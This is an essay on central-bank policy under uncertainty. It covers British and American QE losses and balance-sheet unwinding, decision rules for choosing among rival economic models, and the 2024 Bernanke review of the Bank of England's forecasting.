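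In the New Economics Foundation's *How the Bank of England has wasted billions* (2026), the fund manager Christopher Mahon argues that some of the British loss was avoidable. He puts the total loss at over 5% of GDP, about twice the eurozone's figure and four times the American one. The Bank's bonds had about fourteen years to run on average, compared with six to nine for the Fed's, and long bonds lose more value when yields rise. At its peak the Bank owned 37% of all gilts, while the Fed owned 19% of Treasury bonds. Mahon argues that the very long gilts also did little for the economy, because British mortgages follow short- and medium-term yields. He thinks the Bank could have given the same support more cheaply, but he does not consider QE itself a mistake.

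The Bank argues that the inflation target alone should guide QE, regardless of cost. That would be easier to defend if the Bank had known that long gilts worked better, but it didn't. When the benefits of two options are about equally uncertain, it seems reasonable to choose between them on cost. Australia has since required its central bank to consider benefits, costs, risks and an exit plan before it uses such tools. Still, the loss doesn't show whether QE was worthwhile, because the government borrowed very cheaply while yields were low, and any output that QE saved also brought in taxes. Estimates of how much output it saved are disputed.

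### Selling the bonds

Bernanke told Congress in February 2010 that the Fed expected its balance sheet to shrink in the long run towards historically normal levels. The Fed had held less than $1 trillion in assets before the crisis. Its first serious attempt to reduce its holdings began in 2017 and took them from about $4.5 trillion to $3.8 trillion. In September 2019 banks ran short of reserves, and the cost of borrowing overnight against Treasury bonds more than doubled in a day. Within weeks the Fed was buying again. It bought far more during the pandemic, and its holdings reached about $9 trillion in 2022.

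The Fed's holdings are now around $6.8 trillion, and Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) says that the Fed has found it cannot reduce them much more without risking volatile money markets. Banks and regulators have adapted to plentiful reserves. The Fed now controls its policy rate by paying interest on reserves, which works only if banks hold a lot of them. To shrink its holdings much further, the Fed would have to change how it sets short-term rates, and regulators would have to let banks hold less emergency cash, which some think would make the banking system riskier. In June 2026 the Fed was still buying short-term Treasury bills to keep reserves high enough.

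Kevin Warsh, who had become Fed chairman the month before, was a longtime critic of its large holdings. He appointed a task force on the balance sheet. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports that he thinks the holdings distort market prices and draw the Fed into decisions that belong to elected officials. Many economists and some Fed officials reply that the present system controls short-term rates very well and that the distortion is not real. Warsh expects the task force to send its recommendations to the FOMC in early 2027.

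Britain has gone further. By 4 November 2026 the Bank's gilt holdings had fallen to £482.4 billion, 46% below their January 2022 peak, according to Financial News' *Healey lowers Bank of England gilt portfolio limit* (2026). The Bank let some gilts mature and sold others, partly to give itself room to use its balance sheet again in a future crisis. This disproves the strongest form of the Lords' worry, that nobody could reverse QE.

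But sixteen years after the first purchases, the MPC's members still disagreed about the effects of the sales and how much scarcity matters. In September 2025 they voted seven to two to reduce the gilt stock by £70 billion over the next year, down from £100 billion the year before. The chief economist, Huw Pill, wanted to keep to £100 billion because he thought the effect on markets was small. Catherine Mann wanted £62 billion. Bank officials had once said the process should be like "watching paint dry", but MNI's *BOE WATCH* described that view as under scrutiny after research found larger effects on yields.

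A year later the MPC stopped selling its longest-dated gilts, as Lyon (2026) reported in *Bank of England HOLDS interest rates and overhauls bond sale programme*, and set sales at £20 billion a year. It now plans to finish unwinding the gilts it holds for monetary policy by the end of 2034, nearly 26 years after it bought the first of them. The Bank will keep another £120 billion of the longest-dated gilts to back banknotes. It would prefer to sell gilts to the government instead of the market, if the Treasury agrees.

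One of the Bank of England's purchase programmes was easy to undo. In September 2022 a sudden fall in gilt prices forced pension funds to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in under three weeks, having announced in advance when it would stop, and had sold them all by the middle of January 2023. It was repairing a market and could see when the market had recovered, whereas the larger programmes had no comparable finishing point. A normal balance sheet has also been hard to define. *A welfare analysis of the central bank balance sheet* (2026), a Bank staff paper published in August, addresses the still unsettled question of how large the balance sheet should be once the economy no longer needs QE.

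## Choosing a policy that works under several rival models

The MPC settled its disagreement about gilt sales by voting. Economists have more formal methods for choosing a policy when several models are plausible. These methods start from a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is, but differ in how they treat uncertainty about which model is right.

### Doubt about the strength of the tool

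Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an instrument works. Say a central bank wants to close a gap of *g*, and moving its instrument by *x* closes *ex* of it. The bank doesn't know *e*, only that it has mean *b* and variance *s*². The loss is the square of the gap that remains, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. Averaged over the possible values of *e*, the loss is

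(*g* − *bx*)² + *s*²*x*².

The first term comes from the gap the bank expects to leave. The second is the spread in outcomes that the bank adds by acting, and it grows with the square of the move. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −2*b*(*g* − *bx*) + 2*s*²*x* = 0, or

*x* = *bg* / (*b*² + *s*²).

With *b* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, the best move is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. A bank that was sure of *b* would move by 2, but here that move has an expected loss of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the smaller one. Moving slightly less than 2 adds almost no loss from undershooting, while any reduction in the move narrows the spread of outcomes.

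Doubt about the size of the gap doesn't have this effect, as long as it is unrelated to the doubt about the instrument. It adds the same uncertainty to the outcome whatever the bank does, so the bank should act on its best estimate of the gap. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Brainard's result is an argument for caution, meaning a smaller total response. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* distinguishes this from gradualism, which spreads the response over time.

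Central bankers liked this result. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman in the mid-1990s, thought a central bank should work out the right response "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from Australia's central bank. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) made a similar case during the Fed's third round of bond purchases. But Blinder admitted that the result was not robust.

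### Doubt that calls for a bigger move

Inflation is persistent if a rise in it tends to last. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) showed that a central bank may do best to respond more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Craine had found the same in a simpler model in 1979, according to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023).

A simple example shows why. Inflation is 2 points above target. The bank can lower it by *x* now, losing 0.64*x*² in output, and a fraction *a* of the remaining excess carries over to next year. If the bank knows that *a* is 0.8, it minimises 0.64(2 − *x*)² + 0.64*x*² and lowers inflation by 1 point. If *a* is 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, the first coefficient rises to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and the best move is 1.11 points. A larger move reduces the spread of outcomes here because the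 uncertain number multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves alone, whereas in Brainard's case it multiplies the bank's move, so a smaller move reduces the spread.

*The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Tetlow, 2018) calculates the size of the effect in a small model of the economy. Policymakers in the model believed that persistence lay anywhere between 0.76 and 1, with an average of 0.88. They did best by acting as if it were about 0.94, because underestimating persistence did more harm than overestimating it. If they refused to assign probabilities and prepared for the worst, they acted as if it were 1.

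Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, found that assuming high persistence when it was moderate raised a central bank's losses by about 9% relative to the best policy, while the opposite mistake raised them by 60%. For the European Central Bank in early 2023, they calculated that insuring against high persistence meant a peak policy rate up to 0.6 percentage points above the 3.7% in their baseline. In their simulations, a bank that waited five quarters to learn the true persistence then had to raise rates sharply, and inflation still took much longer to come down. The percentages depend on the range of persistence they chose to consider, but Tetlow found a similar asymmetry.

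Caution has another problem if people expect it, because firms set prices in anticipation of what the central bank will do. Jerome Powell, when he chaired the Fed, compared Brainard's advice to starting an untested medicine at "a somewhat smaller dose", but the comparison leaves out this effect, since a patient's illness doesn't depend on the dose they expect. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a model in which the cautious bank ends up raising its rate just as much, with inflation further from target. If people take time to understand the shock, the bank can still be cautious, but only at first.

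### Averaging, worst cases and regret

Suppose a committee, like the MPC in November 2026, doesn't know whether an energy price shock will persist. It can hold its rate, raise it by half the usual amount, or raise it by the full amount. The losses below are invented.

| | Shock passes | Shock persists | Average loss, 10% chance it persists | Average loss, 30% chance | Worst case | Largest regret |
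|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 9 |
| Half move | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Full move | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

A committee can weight each loss by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest average loss. It then holds if the chance of persistence is below 25%, moves halfway if it is between 25% and 57%, and makes the full move if it is higher. To choose between holding and moving halfway, members only have to agree on whether the probability is above 25%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

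Under the worst-case rule, or minimax, the committee finds the largest loss in each row and chooses the row where that loss is smallest. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it selects the half move whether the probability is 10%, 30% or one in a million. This is attractive when nobody can defend a probability, but otherwise it wastes information. At 10%, the average loss from the half move is more than twice that from holding.

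The minimax regret rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss a committee suffers and the smallest loss it could have had if it had known what was coming. If the shock persists, the smallest available loss is 1, so the regret from holding is 10 − 1 = 9. The half move has the smallest maximum regret, 3, so here the rule selects the same policy as the worst-case rule.

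These rules don't always agree. Suppose a persistent shock did an extra 10 points of damage whatever the committee chose, making the losses 20, 14 and 11. The worst-case rule would now pick the full move, although the benefit of moving hasn't changed. Averaging and regret would give the same answers as before. But the regret rule's choice can depend on an option it rejects. Suppose this second set of losses also included an emergency move, with a loss of 12 if the shock passes and 5 if it persists. The rule would reject the emergency move, whose largest regret is 12. But adding it raises the half move's largest regret to 9, so the rule would now choose the full move, whose largest regret is 6.

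### Where the probabilities come from

*Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) proposes averaging over models, with weights drawn from data. The economist gives each model a starting probability, multiplies it by how probable the observed data were under that model, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two models start with equal probabilities and the data were four times as probable under one of them, the weights become 80% and 20%. The calculation penalises models with many adjustable parameters, which can fit almost anything after the fact.

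The usual alternative is to pick the best-fitting model and choose the best policy under it. Brock and colleagues argue that this is often inappropriate, because doubt about the model is part of the risk. In the table, a committee that considered only the likelier model would hold, ignoring a 30% chance of losing 10.

Averaging needs a list of models, a starting probability for each and a loss for each policy under each model. The list is the weak point, because the weights add up to one even if every model on it is wrong. Near-copies of a model also inflate its theory's share of the weight unless the economist corrects for them. This matters because the lists get long. *Comments on Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, a set of slides on later work by the same three economists, counts 128 specifications, 64 variants of each of two basic models. Data from calm years are also little help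 in judging which model will hold up after a kind of shock that didn't occur in those years.

### Preparing for errors around one model

In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent (2001) study economies in which everyone, including the central bank, knows that their models are approximate. Under their method, robust control, the policymaker starts with a single model that they regard as a decent approximation, considers a range of slightly different models around it, and picks the policy whose worst result across that range is least bad. Economists often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent who may distort the model, within limits, to do the most harm.

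The limit largely determines which policy is chosen. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) sets it by relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose, in the table's example, that the committee's best guess is a 10% chance of persistence. If it allows for anything up to 20%, holding still has the smallest worst average (2.0, against 2.4 for the half move). If it allows for anything up to 30%, the half move has the smallest (2.6, against 3.0 for holding still).

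In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use detection error probabilities to limit how far the distorted model can differ from the preferred one. These probabilities measure how often a statistician with the available data would mistake the distorted model for the preferred one. There is little point in guarding against a distortion that would be easy to detect. But the approach protects only against models close to the preferred one, and the committee's main disagreement may be between models that are very different.

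*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) showed how badly a policy designed for one model can perform in another. It used three models of the American economy. In one, households and firms react to where they expect interest rates to go. In another, they go by the past, and the third mixes the two. Levin and Williams worked out the best policy for each model, ran it in the others, and measured how far its loss exceeded the lowest achievable there. For comparison, the American economy's loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

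The best policies for the forward-looking model made the backward-looking economy unstable in every case, with swings that grew without limit. These policies set each interest rate by building on the last one, so a small rise means more will follow. This works well when people anticipate the later rises, but when nobody does, the rate keeps climbing long after it should have stopped. Policies that other economists had designed by robust control around the forward-looking model depended even more on the last interest rate, so they failed in the same way.

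### How much error each model can take

Levin and Williams borrowed the idea of fault tolerance from engineering to explain when a compromise exists. A model is fault tolerant if the loss rises only slowly when one setting of its best policy is changed. When two models are both tolerant, almost any policy between their two best policies is acceptable. When only one is tolerant, the policy should stay close to what is best under the other. When neither is tolerant and their best policies lie far apart, any compromise leads to large losses, and in extreme cases every policy is disastrous under at least one of the models.

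A single rule worked reasonably well in all three of their models, provided that policymakers cared about output as well as inflation. With equal weight on both, a rule that minimised the average loss across the models came within 26% of the best result in the forward-looking model, 15% in the mixed one and 12% in the backward-looking one. The rule had three settings, for the last interest rate, inflation and the output gap. Doubling the number of settings hardly helped, which fits an earlier finding by Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, that complicated rules perform poorly when moved from one model to another. In five further models, the rule did between 5% and 52% worse than the best policy, which is respectable given that it was chosen without them.

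When only inflation counted, no good compromise existed, and the average loss was about 60% above the best. Levin and Williams suggest thinking of each model as the view of one committee member. Members who share the same goals can then find a policy they all accept even if they disagree deeply about how the economy works, but whether they can depends partly on what those goals are.

The worst-case rule did poorly in this test because of the problem shown by the extra 10 points of damage in the table. The mixed economy was volatile under any policy, so its losses dominated the calculation. Compared with averaging, the worst-case rule lowered the loss there from 22.5 to 21.5 but raised it in the backward-looking economy from 12.7 to 21.5, a trade few committees would knowingly accept.

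Fault tolerance is a diagnostic tool, and it can mislead because it changes one setting at a time when settings can interact. Levin and Williams also assumed that policymakers observe the output gap without error, which no central bank can do.

### An unlikely model and the inflation of the 1970s

American inflation stayed high for about a decade after the evidence had turned against the theory that seemed to justify it. In *The conquest of US inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2005) asked whether hedging across models could explain the delay. They simulated a central bank that used each quarter's data to update its weights on three versions of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the first, a country can have permanently lower unemployment if it accepts higher inflation. In the second, the trade-off is only temporary. In the third, associated with Robert Lucas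 and Sargent himself, only surprise inflation affects unemployment, so the bank gains nothing from planned inflation and should aim for zero.

The model with a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment had almost all the weight in the 1960s. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and that model's weight fell nearly to zero within five years. By 1975 the bank was almost certain of the Lucas-Sargent version. Yet it did not aim for zero inflation, and at the end of 1979 its best plan was to lower inflation from 9.75% to 6.25% over two years.

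The two discredited models were responsible because, as estimated at the time, they implied that a quick move to zero inflation would bring unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. For most of the period up to 1985, that policy had an infinite expected loss under at least one of them, which made the average loss infinite as long as that model had any probability above zero. A milder form of this appears if the table's loss from holding when the shock persists is raised from 10 to 1,000. A committee that averages would then refuse to hold if the probability of persistence were above about 0.2%. With losses that extreme, averaging behaves much like the worst-case rule.

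The explanation is more convincing as a warning than as history. The economists whom Cogley and Sargent quote from 1978 believed the gloomy models. Arthur Okun put the cost of lowering inflation by one point through recession at about $200 billion, roughly 10% of a year's output. Officials who trusted such figures could justify delay without hedging against models they thought unlikely. The imaginary bank also fits the record only loosely. Its chosen inflation rate was often higher and more erratic than actual inflation, which had fallen sharply by the time zero inflation became acceptable under both gloomy models. Cogley and Sargent themselves see some truth in the rival explanations, such as the Fed's slowness to notice that the sustainable rate of unemployment had risen.

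The gloomy forecasts also depended on using unemployment to explain inflation. When Cogley and Sargent reversed the equations and used inflation to explain unemployment, the estimated loss of output from disinflation in 1979 fell from more than half a year's output to about nothing. A method that rejects any policy that looks disastrous in a single model therefore gives a lot of power to whoever estimated that model. One remedy, called Occam's window, is to drop models whose probability falls below a set threshold. That would have let the imaginary bank act sooner, but it would also discard a correct warning that looked improbable. It seems wiser to check first whether the frightening prediction holds up under a reasonable change in method.

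### Whole diets as a hedge

Dietary advice can hedge in much the same way, although nutrition scientists don't usually write down loss functions. Separate theories link saturated fat, sugar, salt and a lack of fibre to chronic disease, and some have more support than others. Advice to cut fat is a bet that fat is the main cause, and it can backfire if people eat more carbohydrate instead, as the Advisory Committee feared in 2000.

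A diet of vegetables, fruit, beans, nuts, whole grains and fish is low in saturated fat, added sugar and salt, and high in fibre. It is therefore a good diet under each of the rival theories, though it may not be ideal under any of them. Recommending it also gives people something to eat in place of the foods they cut. The 2015–2020 Dietary Guidelines centred their advice on such eating patterns and described American, Mediterranean and vegetarian versions, while keeping numerical limits on saturated fat, added sugar and sodium.

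Researchers can test a whole diet without knowing which part of it matters. In the DASH trial of the 1990s, they fed 459 adults one of three diets for eight weeks. A diet rich in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy, with less saturated fat, lowered systolic blood pressure by 5.5 millimetres of mercury more than a typical American diet did. Adding only fruit and vegetables achieved about half of that. The trial couldn't show how much each of the other changes contributed, but people can follow the diet without knowing this. The trial measured only blood pressure, not strokes or heart attacks.

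This hedge does not protect against errors that the theories share. If people who eat more vegetables are healthier mainly for reasons other than diet, studies of fibre, fat and whole diets will all mislead in the same direction. Advice about overall dietary patterns is also too general when one theory is clearly right. Industrial trans fats raise the risk of heart disease, and removing them from the food supply protects even people who will never eat a Mediterranean diet.

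The January 2026 edition's advice on vegetables and sugary drinks holds up under most theories, which may be why even the edition's critics at the Nutrition Policy Institute agreed with it. Its emphasis on meat and full-fat dairy is riskier. That emphasis does little harm if saturated fat matters less than most nutrition scientists think, but a good deal if they are right. Keeping to the edition's 10% cap on saturated fat would limit the harm, but a family that follows the pictures of steak and cheese may exceed it. Beans and fish would supply protein without the same risk.

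## Forecasting with many models: the Bank of England and the 2024 Bernanke review

In theory, economists can combine rival models by giving each one a weight. The Bank of England also uses many models, but its staff and the MPC combine them mostly through discussion and publish one main forecast. In 2023, after British inflation had risen above 10%, the Bank's directors asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, to review this process. He and his team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the meetings that led up to the November 2023 decision. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) described able staff working with neglected tools, and found that their forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other forecasters.

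### From one quarter's forecast to the next

The Bank's central model, COMPASS, is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Economists build such models from assumptions about how households and firms make choices over time, and require all those choices to fit together. COMPASS has 18 observed variables. Its households and firms make the best use of all available information, although wages and prices adjust slowly. The households and firms also expect inflation to be 2% in the long run, whatever has happened recently, so in simulations inflation always returns to the target, and tends to do so too fast. The model has no detailed financial or energy sector.

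By 2023 the staff no longer used COMPASS to predict how a change in interest rates would affect the economy, arguably the main thing a central bank needs a model for. They used a separate model for that, with more detail on households, companies and banks. Other models covered single sectors, and some were purely statistical, extrapolating from past patterns with little or no economic theory. The staff used COMPASS mainly to add up the results and keep the accounts consistent.

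A forecast round begins five or six weeks before the policy meeting, when the statistics office publishes the national accounts. The staff update the previous quarter's forecast. They settle the current quarter and the next one first, using recent data and forecasts for the prices of individual goods and services, and the rest of the three-year forecast must be consistent with those figures. Three to four weeks before the meeting, MPC members see a provisional version and ask for changes. After several more meetings, they approve the forecast as their "best collective judgement", a phrase nobody has defined. Members vote individually on the policy rate, but they have no formal way to dissent from the forecast.

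The forecast also depends on where the policy rate will go over those three years. The staff use the path implied by market prices, averaged over a period that usually ends a week before the meeting. The MPC doesn't supply its own path, partly to avoid taking a public position on its future decisions. The staff also assume that the government will do only what it has already announced. Members may not believe either assumption. In August 2022 the forecast assumed that the government would give households no further help with energy bills, although most people expected it to. In November 2022 markets expected higher interest rates than MPC members probably did, and largely for that reason the MPC forecast a long recession, which never came.

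### How judgement can hide a failing model

Every central bank that Bernanke studied adjusts its models' results by hand, and is right to. Staff hear from businesses before the official statistics appear, and they know what their models leave out. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, cites earlier research attributing much of the Bank's advantage over statistical models between 1997 and 2006 to judgement.

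Problems arise when the staff make the same correction repeatedly. Suppose that each point of inflation above target adds 0.5 points to wage growth, but the model uses 0.2. When inflation is 4 points above target, the model's wage forecast is 1.2 points too low. The staff add 1.2 points, and the published forecast looks fine. Then energy prices push inflation to 9 points above target. The model's forecast is now 2.7 points too low, and the old correction covers less than half of the gap. When inflation returns to target, the model is right again, but a forecast that still includes the correction is 1.2 points too high.

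The numbers are invented, but the MPC had made a correction like this. Its members had come to believe that inflation fed into wages more strongly, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for wages and inflation. They may well have been right. But the staff usually started each forecast by updating the last one, and added new judgements to those from earlier rounds. Bernanke called this habit "incrementalism" and warned that it could delay the discovery that the economy had changed or that a model was wrong.

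A fixed correction is also little help in choosing a policy. In the example, adding 1.2 points corrects one wage forecast, but the model still understates how much wages would slow if a higher policy rate brought inflation down. Bernanke therefore wanted the staff to look most closely at variables whose forecasts consistently came from judgement instead of a model. They could also rerun a forecast without a judgement to see how much it changed the result. That was difficult in 2023, because they often had to move results from one model to another by hand.

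### What the accuracy comparisons measured

Bernanke compared forecasts made one year ahead with what happened. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. He calculated it by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large misses count heavily.

| | Bank of England | Other central banks | Outside forecasters of the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.64 | 0.38 to 1.02 | 0.62 |
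| Inflation, 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 0.46 to 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Inflation, mid-2021 to 2023 | 4.60 | 3.07 to 5.01 | 4.67 |
| Growth, 2015–19 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Growth, 2020 to early 2021 | 12.95 | 4.44 to 7.23 | 12.85 |
| Growth, mid-2021 to 2023 | 3.75 | 0.99 to 4.99 | 3.90 |
| Unemployment, 2015–19 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment, 2020 to early 2021 | 0.84 | 0.59 to 2.85 | 0.76 |
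| Unemployment, mid-2021 to 2023 | 1.55 | 0.42 to 2.03 | 1.66 |

The inflation comparison covers the central banks of the euro area, Sweden, Canada, Norway and New Zealand. Fewer of them had comparable forecasts for growth and unemployment. Bernanke left out the Fed because its forecasts allowed only one comparison a year.

The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation after mid-2021 was seven times what it had been before the pandemic. The Bank still ranked fourth for accuracy among the six central banks compared, ahead of the European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank. Its growth forecasts for 2020 were much worse than those of the other five, but outside forecasters of the British economy did almost as badly, so British output was probably just harder to predict that year.

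These figures are good evidence that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting. They are much weaker evidence about its models, because the published forecast also contains judgement and assumptions about interest rates and government policy. A poor model with skilful corrections could get the same score as a good model. The forecasters were also not independent of one another. The Bank's inflation errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the outside forecasters, and Coroneo suggests that such similarity may arise partly because both relied on the same market path for interest rates. If the whole profession misunderstood inflation, the Bank would still rank in the middle. The last period also covers only ten quarters, and the rise in gas prices hit Britain and the euro area harder than some of the other economies.

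Comparing the Bank's forecasts with simple methods avoids some of these problems. Coroneo compared its inflation forecasts with an assumption that inflation will stay where it is and with an equation that uses only past inflation. From 2019 to 2023, the Bank's average miss one year ahead was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for assuming no change and 2.8 for the equation. Two years ahead, the Bank and the equation both missed by about 3 points, and three years ahead the equation did slightly better. In the calmer years from 2014 to 2018, the Bank was clearly more accurate at two years, with an average miss of 0.9 points against 1.3.

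Coroneo concludes that the Bank's forecasts remained relatively accurate. That is fair for the first year of the forecasts, but the Bank's advantage disappeared after that, when the policy rate has most of its effect on inflation. With only twenty quarters in each half of the sample, small differences in accuracy mean little. However well the equation forecasts, it is no substitute for the Bank's models, because it doesn't include the policy rate and so the MPC could not use it to compare a rise with a cut.

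### What Bernanke recommended

Most of Bernanke's criticism was about the Bank's tools. The Bank had a database of several million series, but its software was so outdated that staff needed extra programs for simple jobs such as extracting a series or drawing a chart. He urged the Bank to finish replacing the software and to feed data into the models automatically. He also wanted dedicated staff to maintain the models, re-estimate them as new data arrived, and test them under unusual conditions.

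COMPASS needed to be replaced or at least thoroughly rebuilt. Bernanke left the choice of a new model to the Bank but listed features it should have. The new framework should allow long-run inflation expectations to drift away from the target, and wages and prices to push each other up. It should cover finance, housing and energy in detail, and put more emphasis on supply, including broken supply chains and changes in the number of people available for work.

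Bernanke wanted the Bank to keep people who understood the models, by promoting staff for expertise in one subject and rewarding researchers for building and maintaining models. Respondents to a small staff survey had spent about three years in their current role on average, and many believed that the best way to get promoted was to move to another job. Of those who had been promoted, 45 had done so only by applying for a vacancy and 18 only within their existing role. Among staff in the areas that feed into the forecast, 45% of those with doctorates spent a moderate or substantial amount of time on it, compared with 73% of the rest.

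The staff would learn from errors by rerunning old forecasts with the energy prices, interest rates and government policies that actually followed. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 2% and it turned out to be 9%. If the rerun gives 6%, wrong assumptions account for 4 points of the error, and the remaining 3 come from the models, the judgements or other shocks. Bernanke wanted the staff and the MPC to meet routinely to discuss that remainder, and to consider abandoning an old assumption instead of making another small adjustment. He also recommended publishing alternative scenarios and dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes, but he advised fixing the tools first.

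### Too timid, or aimed at the wrong fault

Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists in *The Bernanke Review*, many of whom had worked at the Bank or served on the MPC. Chris Giles of the Financial Times complained that Bernanke had recommended changes the Bank's managers already wanted. Giles reasonably asked how the Bank's directors had let its modelling "get into such a mess", and he wanted the Bank to examine its errors in public, as the Office for Budget Responsibility does. Kate Barker, who left the MPC in 2010, was surprised that problems she remembered from that time were still there. Shamik Dhar recalled some of the same problems from running the forecast process thirty years earlier.

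Giles also complained that Bernanke had explained at length what was wrong with using the market's interest rate path, but then declined to recommend that the MPC publish its own. Bernanke called that change "highly consequential" and left it for later. Jens Larsen, a former Bank official, thought this was a missed opportunity. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, thought the caution was justified because people would concentrate even more on a forecast based on the MPC's own path. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do publish such paths, and their staff told Bernanke that people treat them as forecasts, not promises. Adrian Pagan, who had reviewed the Bank's models two decades earlier, warned that Australians had assumed a suggested path would happen.

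Contributors also disagreed about who should be responsible for the forecast. DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the MPC, wanted to hand it to the staff, so that members could spend less time on technical details and more with outside contacts. Jack Meaning, a former adviser at the Bank, argued that members bargain over the forecast, one accepting higher wage growth if another accepts lower unemployment. They can end up with assumptions that contradict each other and a forecast that none of them believes.

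Michael Grady, who produced the Bank's forecast for several years, defended having the MPC agree on a central forecast collectively. He thought it helped members make and explain decisions. He also saw accumulated judgements as a natural part of the forecast, because stripping them out every quarter would only force the staff to impose new ones. But he wanted the staff to begin each round with their own preferred forecast, even if that meant undoing the MPC's earlier judgements. That seems a sensible compromise, since it would show how far the MPC had moved from the staff's reading of the evidence without giving up a common forecast. Barker also wanted the central path to remain the focus of the MPC's work. Ben Nabarro of Citi worried that with several scenarios to choose from, members could avoid settling their differences over strategy.

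David Hendry and John Muellbauer, two Oxford economists writing in Aikman and Barwell's collection, think the main fault was in the theory. The Bank's previous DSGE model had failed badly in the 2008 crisis, and the Bank replaced it with COMPASS, another DSGE model. They argue that the mathematics behind these models breaks down when the average level of a variable shifts. A model that assumes the old average still holds will keep wrongly forecasting a return to it. They also criticise COMPASS for leaving out important ways in which interest rates affect spending, such as through credit and house prices.

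Their criticism of COMPASS is persuasive, but replacing the model with another type may not be enough. Their example of forecasts that keep returning to an old average is the Office for Budget Responsibility's decade of errors on productivity, but that office doesn't use a DSGE model. The comparison between central banks doesn't clearly favour either type of model. The Bank of Canada, which had the smallest inflation error after mid-2021, uses a model with looser links to theory, but the central banks of Norway and New Zealand came next, and both use DSGE models.

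Jagjit Chadha, then director of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, blamed the Bank's decisions more than its models. He pointed out that the Bank's forecast in early 2021 showed strong growth in demand, yet the Bank did not tighten policy until December. In his view, the MPC basically had the tools it needed, and blaming the model would excuse the committee's mistakes. An economist whom Aikman and Barwell do not name similarly argued that judgements about the economy and the effects of QE would have driven policy however the Bank presented its forecasts. This explanation overlaps with the criticism of the models, since a committee whose central model fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2% has little reason to doubt that inflation will come down by itself.

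### The Bank's response and the 2026 energy shock

The Bank of England (2024) replied on the day of publication and committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It had started moving to new data software in early 2023, and was already developing a rebuilt COMPASS and a new model with looser links to theory. It also promised a better method of evaluating forecast errors and a process for using the results to change its models. The Bank said it would introduce the changes in stages. David Aikman, one of the collection's editors, doubted that it could afford the staff to maintain ambitious new tools, since it paid new economists with doctorates about £60,000 a year and the Fed paid about $200,000.

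The energy shock of 2026 means the MPC must again forecast how far higher energy prices will spread to wages and other prices. The MPC became more worried about this between July and November, but the inflation peak it now forecasts is still months away, so the forecast's accuracy is not yet known. Even an accurate forecast would not be enough to show that the Bank's models were right, because an unexpected fall in energy prices could offset a mistake about wages. To check for this, the staff would have to rerun the forecast with actual energy prices.

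## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

Forecasters at the Bank of England use judgement at almost every stage, and so do the MPC members who vote on the policy rate. Economists call this case-by-case approach "discretion". Its critics want a central bank to choose a rule in advance and keep to it. Some think the case for a rule gets stronger the less the bank knows about the economy.

### Friedman's rule for money growth

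In the early 1950s Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, showed how a well-meant policy can make an economy less stable. Let *s* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the swings in output without any policy, *t* the typical size of the swings that policy adds, and *c* the correlation between the two. The variance of output, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

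*s*² + *t*² + 2*cst*.

Without policy the variance would be *s*², so policy reduces it only if *c* is below −*t*/(2*s*). If a central bank's actions are as large as the swings it is trying to offset, the correlation must be below −0.5. At −0.3, the variance would be 40% higher than if the bank had done nothing. With actions half as large and the same correlation, it would be 5% lower.

Friedman doubted that central banks could time their actions well enough. In 18 business cycles, he and Anna Schwartz found that money growth peaked on average about 16 months before business activity, according to a passage quoted in *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015). In individual cycles the lead ranged from 6 to 29 months. A bank could allow for a fixed delay of 16 months by forecasting that far ahead, but it can do little about a delay that might fall anywhere in that range. The 16-month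 average probably overstates the true lag, because the growth rate of anything that rises and falls peaks before its level does. In a smooth four-year cycle, the growth rate peaks a year before the level.

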